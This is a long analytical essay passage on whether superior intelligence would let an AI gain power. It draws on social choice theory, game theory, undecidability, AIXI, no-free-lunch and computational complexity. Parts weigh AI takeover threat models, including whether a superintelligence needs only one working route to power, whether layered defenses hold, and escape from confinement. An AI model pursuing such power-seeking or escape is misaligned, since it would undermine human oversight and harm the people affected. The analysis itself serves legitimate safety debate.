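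A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. One person may explain a city's crime by poverty and another by weak policing, and their explanations affect the remedies they propose. Each problem is also a symptom of another one. The possible solutions can't be completely listed, and the work has no clear end. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, so there is no way to test whether one was correct. Each case is unique, so earlier cases are a poor guide, and experiments are either impossible or unethical. Planners have no "right to be wrong", because other people have to live with the results and nobody can reverse them.

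Several of these difficulties come from a lack of knowledge, and greater intelligence might reduce them. Levine wonders whether a very large language model could do so by modeling much of society. The other difficulties concern what ought to happen and who has the right to decide. The historian H. W. Brands argues in a newsletter essay that these are what usually keep people divided. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights start from different premises, and Brands thinks that no amount of intelligence, human or artificial, would make them agree. As a test, he asks whether you would let your political opponents have the latest AI model. If only a lack of intelligence kept them from agreeing with you, you should want them to have it. Many people would instead expect their opponents to use it against them.

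Brands probably underrates how much people disagree about facts. Two voters who disagree about a welfare program may differ over its effect on employment as well as how much inefficiency they will tolerate, and better evidence could settle the question about employment. Some philosophers also think that moral questions have right answers. Levine notes that if they do, a computer might be able to calculate what is best, though he doubts that good moral reasoning works like an algorithm. But a correct moral answer would end a political dispute only if people accepted it.

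An AI could still gain influence over such questions. Levine worries that people will accept its answers to wicked problems because their own answers are not definitively better, and because an AI responds instantly and cheaply. People could hand over many decisions this way even if the AI never found a correct answer to any of them.

### Voting in circles

Brands does propose a machine for settling political conflicts. He imagines a bot called Plato that would find out what every group wanted from the federal budget and choose the budget that best met all the demands. Suppose that Plato knew everyone's wishes perfectly. There might still be no budget that a majority preferred to every alternative, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Three voters and three uses for a budget surplus are enough to show why:

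| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Hospitals | Tax cut | Paying off debt |
| Voter 2 | Tax cut | Paying off debt | Hospitals |
| Voter 3 | Paying off debt | Hospitals | Tax cut |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer hospitals to a tax cut. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a tax cut to paying off debt. Voters 2 and 3 prefer paying off debt to hospitals. Each voter is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. Whichever option Plato chose, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative. Thinking harder wouldn't help, because Plato already has all the information there is.

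If the voters consider the options two at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between hospitals and the tax cut, hospitals win and then lose to paying off debt. If the first vote is between the tax cut and paying off debt, the tax cut wins and then loses to hospitals. The option left out of the first vote always wins, at least if everyone votes honestly. The lack of a correct answer therefore gives more power to an agent that sets the order, because it could get any of the three results.

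The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Arrow's theorem, which he first published in the article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), concerns rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and turn them all into one collective ranking. In its standard modern form, it shows that with at least two voters, a finite number of them, and at least three options, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

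- **Every case:** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the result is always a consistent ranking. If it puts x above y and y above z, it must put x above z.
- **Unanimity:** If every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- **Independence:** The collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y, and not on where anyone places z.
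- **No dictator:** There is no single voter whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce a circle. Arrow showed that no rule meets these conditions for every possible set of rankings, but many particular sets cause no trouble. With only two options, majority voting meets the conditions. It also avoids circles if an odd number of voters choose among tax rates and each voter likes a rate less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. A rule can also escape the theorem by using how strongly people feel, as Brands's Plato would, but someone then has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Arrow did not show that groups can't reach decisions or that no outcome is morally best.

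Dictatorship, however, meets the other three conditions. The theorem is an obstacle to combining many people's preferences fairly, so it doesn't constrain an agent that consults only its own.

### When the other side can force a win

Opponents are a different kind of obstacle. If two agents want incompatible things, at least one of them will fail, even if both are superintelligent. So no level of intelligence guarantees that an agent has a way to get what it wants.

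The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied this for chess in 1913, and the general result is now called Zermelo's theorem. It applies to games in which two players take turns, both can see the whole position, nothing depends on chance, and play must end after a limited number of moves. In every such game, either one player has a strategy that wins against every possible reply, or each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw.

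The usual proof works backwards from the end of the game. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones takes them all and wins. A player facing three must leave one or two, so the opponent wins. A player facing four or five can leave three and win. The same reasoning shows that the player to move loses against correct play whenever the number of stones is a multiple of three.

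If the game starts with 21 stones and a superintelligence moves first, a child can win every time by taking two stones whenever the superintelligence takes one, and one whenever it takes two. The superintelligence could work out at once that its position is lost, but it couldn't find a winning strategy, because none exists. It could still win if the child made a mistake.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, so no player, however intelligent, can beat a program that plays perfectly. For chess, Zermelo's theorem guarantees that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw, but it doesn't show which.

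Conflicts outside games rarely meet the theorem's conditions. The parties hide information, chance plays a part, there are more than two sides, and somebody may make a move nobody had thought of. The theorem therefore can't show whether people could hold off a superintelligence. It does show that in some contests the position alone determines whether a player has a winning strategy, however intelligent the player is.

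### Only one route has to work

People who fear superintelligence can accept nearly all of this. An agent pursuing its own goal needs only one route that works, not a solution to every problem or anyone's agreement that the goal is good. People who seized power, for example, did not first settle their country's moral disputes.

This reply deals well with conflicts of values. An agent with a single clear goal has one ranking of outcomes, so Condorcet's circle and Arrow's theorem don't apply to it. Much of what makes a policy problem wicked also disappears, because the agent knows what counts as success and when to stop. It can also settle for an adequate plan. But the agent still has to act in a unique situation, where it may not be able to experiment first and can't undo its mistakes.

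The reply doesn't work if the goal includes other people's agreement. An AI that had to find a budget everyone regarded as fair would be in the same position as Plato. Many selfish plans also need cooperation, but usually from only some people. A plan to change a law, for example, needs only enough votes in the legislature.

Many possible routes are also no help if they all fail for the same reason. No method will prove a false conjecture. The child with the stones doesn't have to study each of the machine's possible lines of play, because one simple rule defeats them all.

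Ordinary defenses are rarely that complete, but they don't always have to anticipate each attack. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Andrew Lohn (2026) modeled cyberattacks in which every attempt could be different and the attackers could learn from their failures. Lohn found that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can offset very large increases in the scale of attack.

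As a simplified example, suppose an attack has to get through three layers of defense, each of which independently stops 90 percent of attempts. A single attempt then succeeds one time in 1,000. With 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Adding two more layers reduces that chance to about 1 percent, and the attacker would need 100,000 attempts to get back to 63 percent. These results depend on the layers failing independently. An intelligent attacker would look for a weakness that all the layers share, and if it found one, the extra layers would add little protection.

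### No known solution and no solution

A problem that nobody has solved may still have a solution. The problems in djbinder's count had gone unsolved for years, which turned out to be weak evidence that they would stay unsolved. Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently, given a suitable source of answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, and Aaronson says most of the experts had expected the opposite. Likewise, there may be a way for an AI to gain power even if nobody can think of one.

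It is equally mistaken to assume that a solution exists because nobody has proved otherwise. The counterexamples in OpenAI's release disproved conjectures that people could have tried forever to prove. For most real-world plans, no proof is available either that they can work or that they can't.

A proof of impossibility covers only the problem as stated. The machine facing 21 stones has no winning strategy within the rules, but it might persuade the child to go first. An engineer who can't build a device that breaks the laws of physics may find a different device that does the same job. To show that a goal is impossible, a critic would have to rule out every version of the problem that would satisfy the agent.

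Many of the goals that matter to power are known to be achievable from the right starting position, because people have made fortunes, won elections, stolen secrets and overthrown governments. Permanent control over all of humanity has no precedent, and nobody has shown either that some plan would achieve it or that none could.

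## Questions that no procedure can answer

Even when every question of some kind has a correct answer, there may be no procedure that finds all the answers. Logicians proved this in the 1930s. Their results hold for any computer, however fast, so they would also apply to a superintelligence running on computers. Critics of the idea that intelligence brings power sometimes cite these results.

### The halting problem

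Some programs finish and others run forever. A short program could try combinations of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, one after another, and stop if it found one where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It would run forever because, by Fermat's Last Theorem, no such combination exists, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove the theorem.

A general method for telling whether programs stop would have settled that question and many others. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no such method exists. The proof assumes that there is one and derives a contradiction:

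1. Suppose that someone has written a program called Checker. Given the text of any program and an input for it, Checker always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use Checker to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs Checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
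3. Give Contrary its own text. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.

Checker is wrong about Contrary in both cases, so no Checker can always be right. Faster hardware would make no difference, because the proof doesn't depend on speed.

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. A single question is never undecidable. For any one program, either "always print 'stops'" or "always print 'runs forever'" gives the correct answer, though we may not know which. The Checker fails on Contrary, the program that contains it, but a different checker might classify Contrary correctly and fail on some other program. A checker that can also output "don't know" need never be wrong, and programmers use tools of this kind on real software.

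The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has a limited number of possible states, so a program on it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, one could find out which by running the program long enough, but even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

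### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given property, provided that the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it. The theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can do easily.

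The proof shows that solving the new problem would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a tester could determine whether any program ever prints a certain password. To find out whether program P stops on some input, we could write a new program that runs P on that input, with P's output hidden, and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if P stops, so the tester would also determine whether P stops. Similar constructions work for every other property that meets the conditions.

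In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI and conclude that no single method can determine, for every AI model, whether its outputs always meet a given standard. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular AI is safe. They recommend building models whose design guarantees the desired properties, including that they always halt. Guaranteed halting would make more questions about a model answerable, but the model could still do a lot of damage before halting.

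Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) concerns proofs. It applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them, that meets three conditions:

- A computer program could list everything that the system proves.
- The system can express and prove basic facts about whole numbers.
- The system is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation. (Gödel assumed slightly more than this, and J. B. Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

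Every such system leaves some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

The halting problem helps explain why. Suppose a system proved only true statements about programs and could prove or disprove every statement of the form "this program runs forever". Someone could then build Checker by listing the system's proofs until one proved or disproved that statement for the given program. Because Checker can't exist, there must be some program that runs forever but that the system can't prove runs forever.

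A statement that one system can't prove may be easy to prove in another. Goodstein's theorem concerns sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously but always reach zero eventually. The standard axioms for whole numbers are too weak to prove it, but the axioms of set theory are strong enough. Set theory also leaves some statements unsettled, but this did not prevent mathematicians from proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

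*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes that a safety verifier based on such a system will either fail to certify some safe AIs or certify some unsafe ones. The first failing is much milder, because people who used only certified AIs would lose some harmless ones but still be protected.

### AIXI, the best possible agent

AIXI is the theoretical agent that maximizes the Legg–Hutter score, which measures expected success across all computable tasks. Marcus Hutter devised it to work out what an agent should do if it had unlimited computing power.

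AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world. Its forecast of what it will observe, given its actions, is a weighted average of their forecasts:

ξ(observations | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(observations | actions)

Here ν is one possible environment and K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, as in the Legg–Hutter score. As observations, including rewards, come in, the environments that predicted them well gain weight relative to the others. AIXI then considers every possible sequence of actions and responses, either stopping at a time horizon or discounting later rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

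Suppose one candidate world takes 10 bits to describe and produces heads and tails at random, while another takes 12 bits and strictly alternates, beginning with heads. The random world starts out four times as likely. Each toss that fits the alternation halves that advantage, because the toss was certain in the alternating world and had a probability of one half in the random one. After two of these tosses the worlds are equally likely, and after five the alternating one is eight times as likely.

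This way of predicting, called Solomonoff induction, learns extremely fast. If a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number proportional to the square root of E (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*).

No computer can run AIXI. Its weighted average includes every program that describes an environment, and some programs run for a very long time without producing output. Because of the halting problem, no general method can determine whether such a program will ever produce any.

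Genewein and colleagues' claim that ever more powerful systems can approximate AIXI "from below" needs a qualification. For AIXI as Hutter first defined it, Leike and Hutter proved that no program can output one provisional answer after another and eventually settle on AIXI's choice, even if nobody has to be able to tell when it has settled. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and a finite calculation may never reveal the tie. Another is that the original formula counts only futures in which the agent's interaction with the world never ends. Such a program does exist for a different formula and an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

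That program would still be useless in practice. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sets out to construct a time-limited version that does at least as well as any program within a set length and time per step. This version needs a constant multiple of that time, and the multiple roughly doubles with each bit added to the length limit. For programs of up to 100 bits, which are tiny, the multiple is about 10^30.

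So no machine can reach the highest score. But we can't infer from this how far above people a machine could get, because people are below the maximum too. Genewein and colleagues see some reason to think that current methods could make much more progress. Training a large model to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a limited approximation to Solomonoff induction that improves with scale, and planning could be added. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

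AIXI is also a poor model of an agent competing for power. It considers only computable worlds, but it isn't computable itself, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. It can't represent itself as a machine that someone might switch off, or plan for a rival of the same kind. Genewein and colleagues point to a recent extension of the theory that addresses both problems.

### No free lunch

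The no-free-lunch theorem is the result critics have used most directly against general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search problems in 1997. It concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value. A search method checks one solution at a time, learns only its value and never repeats one. If every possible assignment of values is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average.

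The smallest interesting case has two solutions, a and b, each with the value 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. A search can check either a first or b first.

| Function | Value at a | Value at b | Values seen, a first | Values seen, b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the aim is to find a 1 on the first look. Each order succeeds for two of the four functions. The last two columns contain the same four results, arranged differently, so the averages are equal for any measure of success that depends only on the values seen.

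The same thing happens with learning. Someone who has seen a 1 at a can rule out functions 1 and 2 but learns nothing about b, which is 0 in function 3 and 1 in function 4. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the general result, which also follows from counting.

Now suppose function 3 never occurs and the other three are equally likely. Searching a first finds a 1 immediately in one case out of three, while searching b first does so in two out of three. A single fact about which problems occur is enough to make one method better.

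Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for the theorem to hold. Any two functions that have the same values in a different arrangement, such as functions 2 and 3, must be equally likely. Real problems are very unlikely to satisfy this. If a cake with 200 grams of sugar tastes good, one with 201 grams almost certainly does too, and shuffling the ratings among the recipes would destroy that pattern. Igel and Toussaint prove that the condition fails for any set of equally likely functions in which the values of neighboring solutions can't differ by the maximum amount.

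François Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay arguing against the intelligence explosion. As quoted by Yudkowsky, he wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. In his view, intelligence therefore makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and humans are specialized in being human just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses.

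Aaronson replied in *Quickies* that the theorem is a trivial statement about random instances of a problem, and that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign". The reply is harsh but correct. If the theorem showed that AI can't be much better than people at solving problems, it would also show that people can't be better than random guessing.

Yudkowsky gave a longer answer, using Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that a coin has some fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is

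(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule gives a probability of heads of one half before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. You can use the rule without knowing in advance which way the coin is biased.

Someone who regards every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely can't learn anything from past tosses about the next one. After a thousand heads in a row, that person still gives tails a 50 percent chance, because a thousand heads followed by a tail was as likely at the start as a thousand and one heads. The no-free-lunch theorem relies on this assumption of equal likelihood.

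Laplace's rule predicts less well than the never-learning predictor if the coin is fair, but the loss is small compared with what it can gain if the coin is biased. When 100 tosses come out 50–50, it gives the observed sequence about an eighth of the probability that the never-learning predictor does. For a thousand heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,001 and the other predictor about 1 in 10^301.

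Yudkowsky then ranks predictors by how general they are. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for one coin. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a few hundred tosses, and it also works for coins with any other bias. If the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule converges on a one-third chance of heads, while a person spots the pattern and predicts nearly every toss. Solomonoff induction would be more general still. Such a ranking makes sense in a world with patterns, and people can function on the Moon because the same physical regularities hold there. Likewise, AIXI can have the best average score because that average gives simple environments more weight.

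Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that showing real problems aren't a uniform random draw doesn't show which algorithm suits them. An algorithm does well only if it matches the problems that actually occur. Scientists normally trust whichever method predicted new data best, but over all possible problems, trusting the one that predicted worst would work just as well. Yudkowsky's answer therefore depends on the assumption that the world will keep having the kinds of patterns our methods detect. Nobody can prove that assumption without circular reasoning, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, but human planning depends on it just as much as a machine's would.

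The argument started again in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

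That is true, but the sliver may contain nearly everything that matters for gaining power. Goldfeder and colleagues don't expect AI to remain below human level either. They propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do useful things humans can't. Most people who worry about superintelligence would worry about such a system, whether or not anyone called it general.

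### Joining incompleteness to unpredictability

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines Gödel's theorem with chaos, the rapid growth of small uncertainties that limits detailed prediction. Its main claim is that no agent can work out, for every environment, how far ahead it can predict. Ganguly says the paper has no new results about incompleteness or chaos separately, so its value depends on the combination, for which it gives only a proof sketch.

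The sketch isn't convincing. The paper's version of Gödel's theorem is closer to a definition of incompleteness. Ganguly also argues that an agent would have to check its predictions over unlimited time, and treats this as a version of the halting problem. But questions about unlimited time can be easy to answer. For example, a program that only prints 1 over and over obviously never stops. To prove the claim, Ganguly would have to show that an agent that knew its own limits could solve the halting problem.

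A similar claim is easy to prove, however. Suppose each environment in a set runs a different program and shows a steady light until the program stops, after which the light flickers chaotically. An agent that could always tell whether its predictions would hold forever could also tell whether any of these programs stops, which no procedure can do in general. Once again, this result concerns a whole class of cases, and an agent may still be able to estimate how long a particular forecast will hold. If errors double every day and a forecast remains useful until they have grown a thousandfold, it is good for about ten days. An agent can also compare its past forecasts with what happened.

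Ganguly suggests that these limits help explain why language models drift off course in long chains of reasoning, but describes this as "illustrative rather than empirical". The paper concludes more strongly that long-horizon reasoning "inevitably" degrades even in highly capable systems, but it reports no experiments that would support this.

### The same limits for people and machines

The theorems apply to people too if a computer could in principle do everything a brain does. Genewein and colleagues mention one person who disputes this, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can reproduce. But nobody has found a person who can reliably solve the halting problem.

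So a superintelligence could not know everything, as both sides already accept, but this doesn't settle how far ahead of people it could be. Suppose a plan depends on the behavior of 100 programs, and human experts can work out what 60 of them do while a machine can work out 95. The theorems are consistent with these or any other numbers, because they rule out only a method that works for all programs. To use undecidability against the claim that intelligence brings power, a critic would have to show that a plan depends on questions the machine can't answer, and that good guesses would not be enough.

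Rice's theorem may even put the people trying to keep control at a disadvantage. Someone defending a computer network wants to know that its software has no exploitable flaws, and no tool can establish that for arbitrary software. An attacker has to find only one flaw. The computer scientist Boaz Barak draws a related lesson from the halting problem, which is that people can already build technologies they understand so poorly that they have to treat them as adversaries. Defenders do have one advantage, since they can choose to run only software designed to be provably secure, while an attacker has to deal with whatever is there.

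An AI would have the same difficulty with other AIs. It could not count on proving what an arbitrary rival would do, or that a more capable successor would share its goals. It could try to design the successor to make a proof possible, but it would not design its rivals.

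## Problems that take too long to compute

Some problems have a procedure that always finds the answer but would take longer than anyone can wait. Computer scientists measure this by an algorithm's running time, the number of basic steps it needs for an input of size n. How quickly that number grows as n increases usually matters more than its size for small inputs.

Suppose a computer can carry out a trillion steps, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. The table gives the largest input it can handle at four rates of growth, both with a trillion steps and with a thousand times as many.

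| Steps needed | Largest input with a trillion steps | With a thousand times more |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| n² | 1 million | about 32 million |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 |

In the last row, the work doubles with each added item. Ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024, so a computer with a thousand times as much computation can handle only about 10 more items, and one with a million times as much can handle about 20 more.

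### P, NP and NP-hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more steps than a constant times some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. The class P contains every yes-or-no problem that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time. NP contains every yes-or-no problem for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if nobody knows a fast way to find one.

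The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability. Given a set of on/off switches and a list of rules such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on", the problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Anyone can quickly check a proposed setting, but the obvious way to find one that works is to try them all, and 100 switches have about 10^30 settings.

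If each rule mentions at most three switches, the problem is called 3-SAT, and it is NP-hard. That means a computer can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would provide one for every problem in NP. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is also NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method.

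Under these definitions, an algorithm must give a correct answer every time. The definitions describe how its running time grows as n increases without limit, not how long a particular problem will take.

### The argument that complexity keeps AI weak

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that AI will not improve itself explosively, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that because some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, people who can work at the boundary of what computers can do "need never fear for lack of work".

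The essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs the general argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to attack it. It has eight steps, here slightly reworded:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to perform belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve problems only slightly larger than the ones others can solve.
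4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So even if an AI becomes the best agent, its long-term consequences will be small.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together have only small consequences.
8. So intelligent AIs will change little in the long run.

Branwen grants that the conclusion follows from the steps, but considers each of the first five questionable or false. The argument is right about problems where the work doubles with each added item. There, a thousand times more computing power lets an agent handle only about ten more items, as step 3 requires. The dispute is over how often an agent has to face such problems.

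### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and the typical case may be easy. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle satisfiability problems in computer security and theorem proving, including some planning problems with millions of variables and rules. Branwen's list of supposedly intractable tasks also includes training deep neural networks, which AI companies do every day. Some important cases of protein folding, which Naam had mentioned, are exponentially hard, but in 2020 the program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods determine them.

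Chess is an even clearer case because mathematicians have proved, not just conjectured, that perfect play takes exponential time in a version of the game for boards of any size. Computers still became far better than people on the ordinary board, since winning only takes better moves than the opponent's. Myhrvold undermines his own argument by citing chess and Go as examples of what AI could already do.

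An agent can't always count on a typical case, however. The sorting method Quicksort is usually faster than merge sort, but an opponent who controls the input can force it to take about n² steps to sort n items, and attackers can use this to overload a computer. The problems a planner gets from nature or commerce will mostly be manageable, but an adversary may choose ones that aren't.

### Exact and approximate answers

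The travelling-salesman problem shows how much an agent can gain by accepting an answer slightly worse than the best. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 different round trips. But Branwen reports that people have found exact solutions for cases with up to 85,900 cities, where the number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits.

Solvers manage this without trying every trip. They keep improving one trip while separately calculating a length that no trip could beat. If the two lengths are equal, the trip is the shortest possible. Otherwise, the gap between them is the most that the trip could still be shortened. By 2007, researchers had found a trip through the 1,904,711 cities of the "World Tour" that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest, which is less than half a kilometer extra per 1,000 kilometers.

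Some NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate. If the cost of travel between two cities can be any number, as with air fares, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a trip within any fixed multiple of the cheapest one unless P equals NP. The newly proved Unique Games Conjecture implies similar limits for many other problems. But these results also concern guarantees for every possible case, and a method without a guarantee may still do well on the cases that come up.

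The World Tour is good evidence against the claim that complexity makes AI helpless, but poor evidence that a superintelligence would be much better at planning routes. People using software have already found a tour that a perfect solver could shorten by at most 0.0474 percent. Intelligence can bring a large advantage only if people with their current tools are far from the best possible result and there is a practical way to do better.

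### Faster machines and better methods

The classes P and NP ignore constant factors. If one agent needs n³ steps and another needs 1,000 times n³, complexity theory puts their methods in the same class, even if the first finishes in a second and the second takes 17 minutes. Branwen points out that careful programming and specialized chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. A complicated algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can also be slower than a simple one for every problem size that matters in practice.

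Naam's argument assumed a fixed amount of computation, but an AI might also acquire more hardware, and large technology companies control millions of processor cores. Branwen admits that the assumption might fit an AI confined to a single computer, but asks how intelligent such a system could be if it couldn't get out. That reply is circular here because it assumes that an intelligent enough system can obtain resources, which is part of what someone claiming that intelligence brings power has to show.

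As the table shows, when the number of steps really does grow exponentially, faster hardware and constant-factor improvements add little to the number of items a method can handle. A better method can add more. With a trillion steps, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps handles 39 items, and a thousand times more hardware raises that to 49. A method that needs 1.1ⁿ steps is still exponential, but it handles 289 items on the original hardware. Finding such a method takes intelligence, so the third step of the complexity argument is weakest where better methods remain undiscovered, though it holds up well where the existing method is already close to the best possible.

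### Changing the problem

An agent can also avoid a hard problem by arranging the world so that the problem doesn't come up. Warehouse robots may be worse than people at finding their way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide them. Self-driving cars can use laser sensors instead of matching human eyesight.

Examples from computer security are more relevant to power. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described many ways the US National Security Agency (NSA) got protected information without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption. For example, it used legal orders to obtain keys and intercepted computers in the mail. Branwen concludes that the exact difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. That seems right, but the NSA relied on staff, money and legal authority, which another agent might lack.

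The later steps of the complexity argument, which concern the value of small advantages, fail in some settings. The second-best bid in an auction wins nothing, even if it was close. Gains can also compound. An agent that does 1 percent better than its rivals in each round, and reinvests everything, is about 145 times ahead after 500 rounds. Step 7 doesn't account for the fact that a million small effects can add up to a large one. In other settings, though, rivals copy an improvement within months, or a company that plans better routes earns only slightly more.

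Branwen says that any one of these objections, if true, would destroy the argument. That is correct if the argument is meant to prove that AI must stay weak, but an AI might still be weak for other reasons, such as a lack of data or access.

Aaronson, in a passage that Branwen quotes, points out that if P and NP are different, that limits human brains as much as computers, and so doesn't favor either side. To defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works.) Aaronson adds that even a proof that P equals NP wouldn't guarantee a robot uprising. How much better than ours those heuristics could be depends on the task, and complexity theory gives no general answer.

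### Two hypotheses that fell in October 2026

Many of the barriers in complexity theory are conjectures that researchers adopted because they had tried for decades to improve on a known algorithm and failed. In the fall of 2026, AI systems overturned several of these conjectures.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and classical methods take about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had sped up both, but never by enough to lower the exponents, and many accepted the hypotheses that this was impossible. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered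 the algorithm that refuted the two hypotheses, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, a proof assistant.

The new algorithm counts triangles in certain networks. Researchers had already shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into triangle problems, originally as evidence that the triangle problems were hard. Because of these translations, a faster solution to one triangle problem also sped up 3SUM, shortest paths and other problems, including one type of RNA structure comparison. A single discovery can therefore remove many assumed barriers at once.

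The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the work by 1,000,000,000^0.0008, or about 1.017, which saves less than 2 percent. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the work to be halved, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. For shortest paths among a million points, the saving is about 0.7 percent. These estimates ignore constant factors and assume the new method adds no overhead, so they probably overstate the gain.

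### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. If this is true, clever methods might reduce the exponent, but never below δn. The hypothesis would be false if P equaled NP, but it could also be false if they differ.

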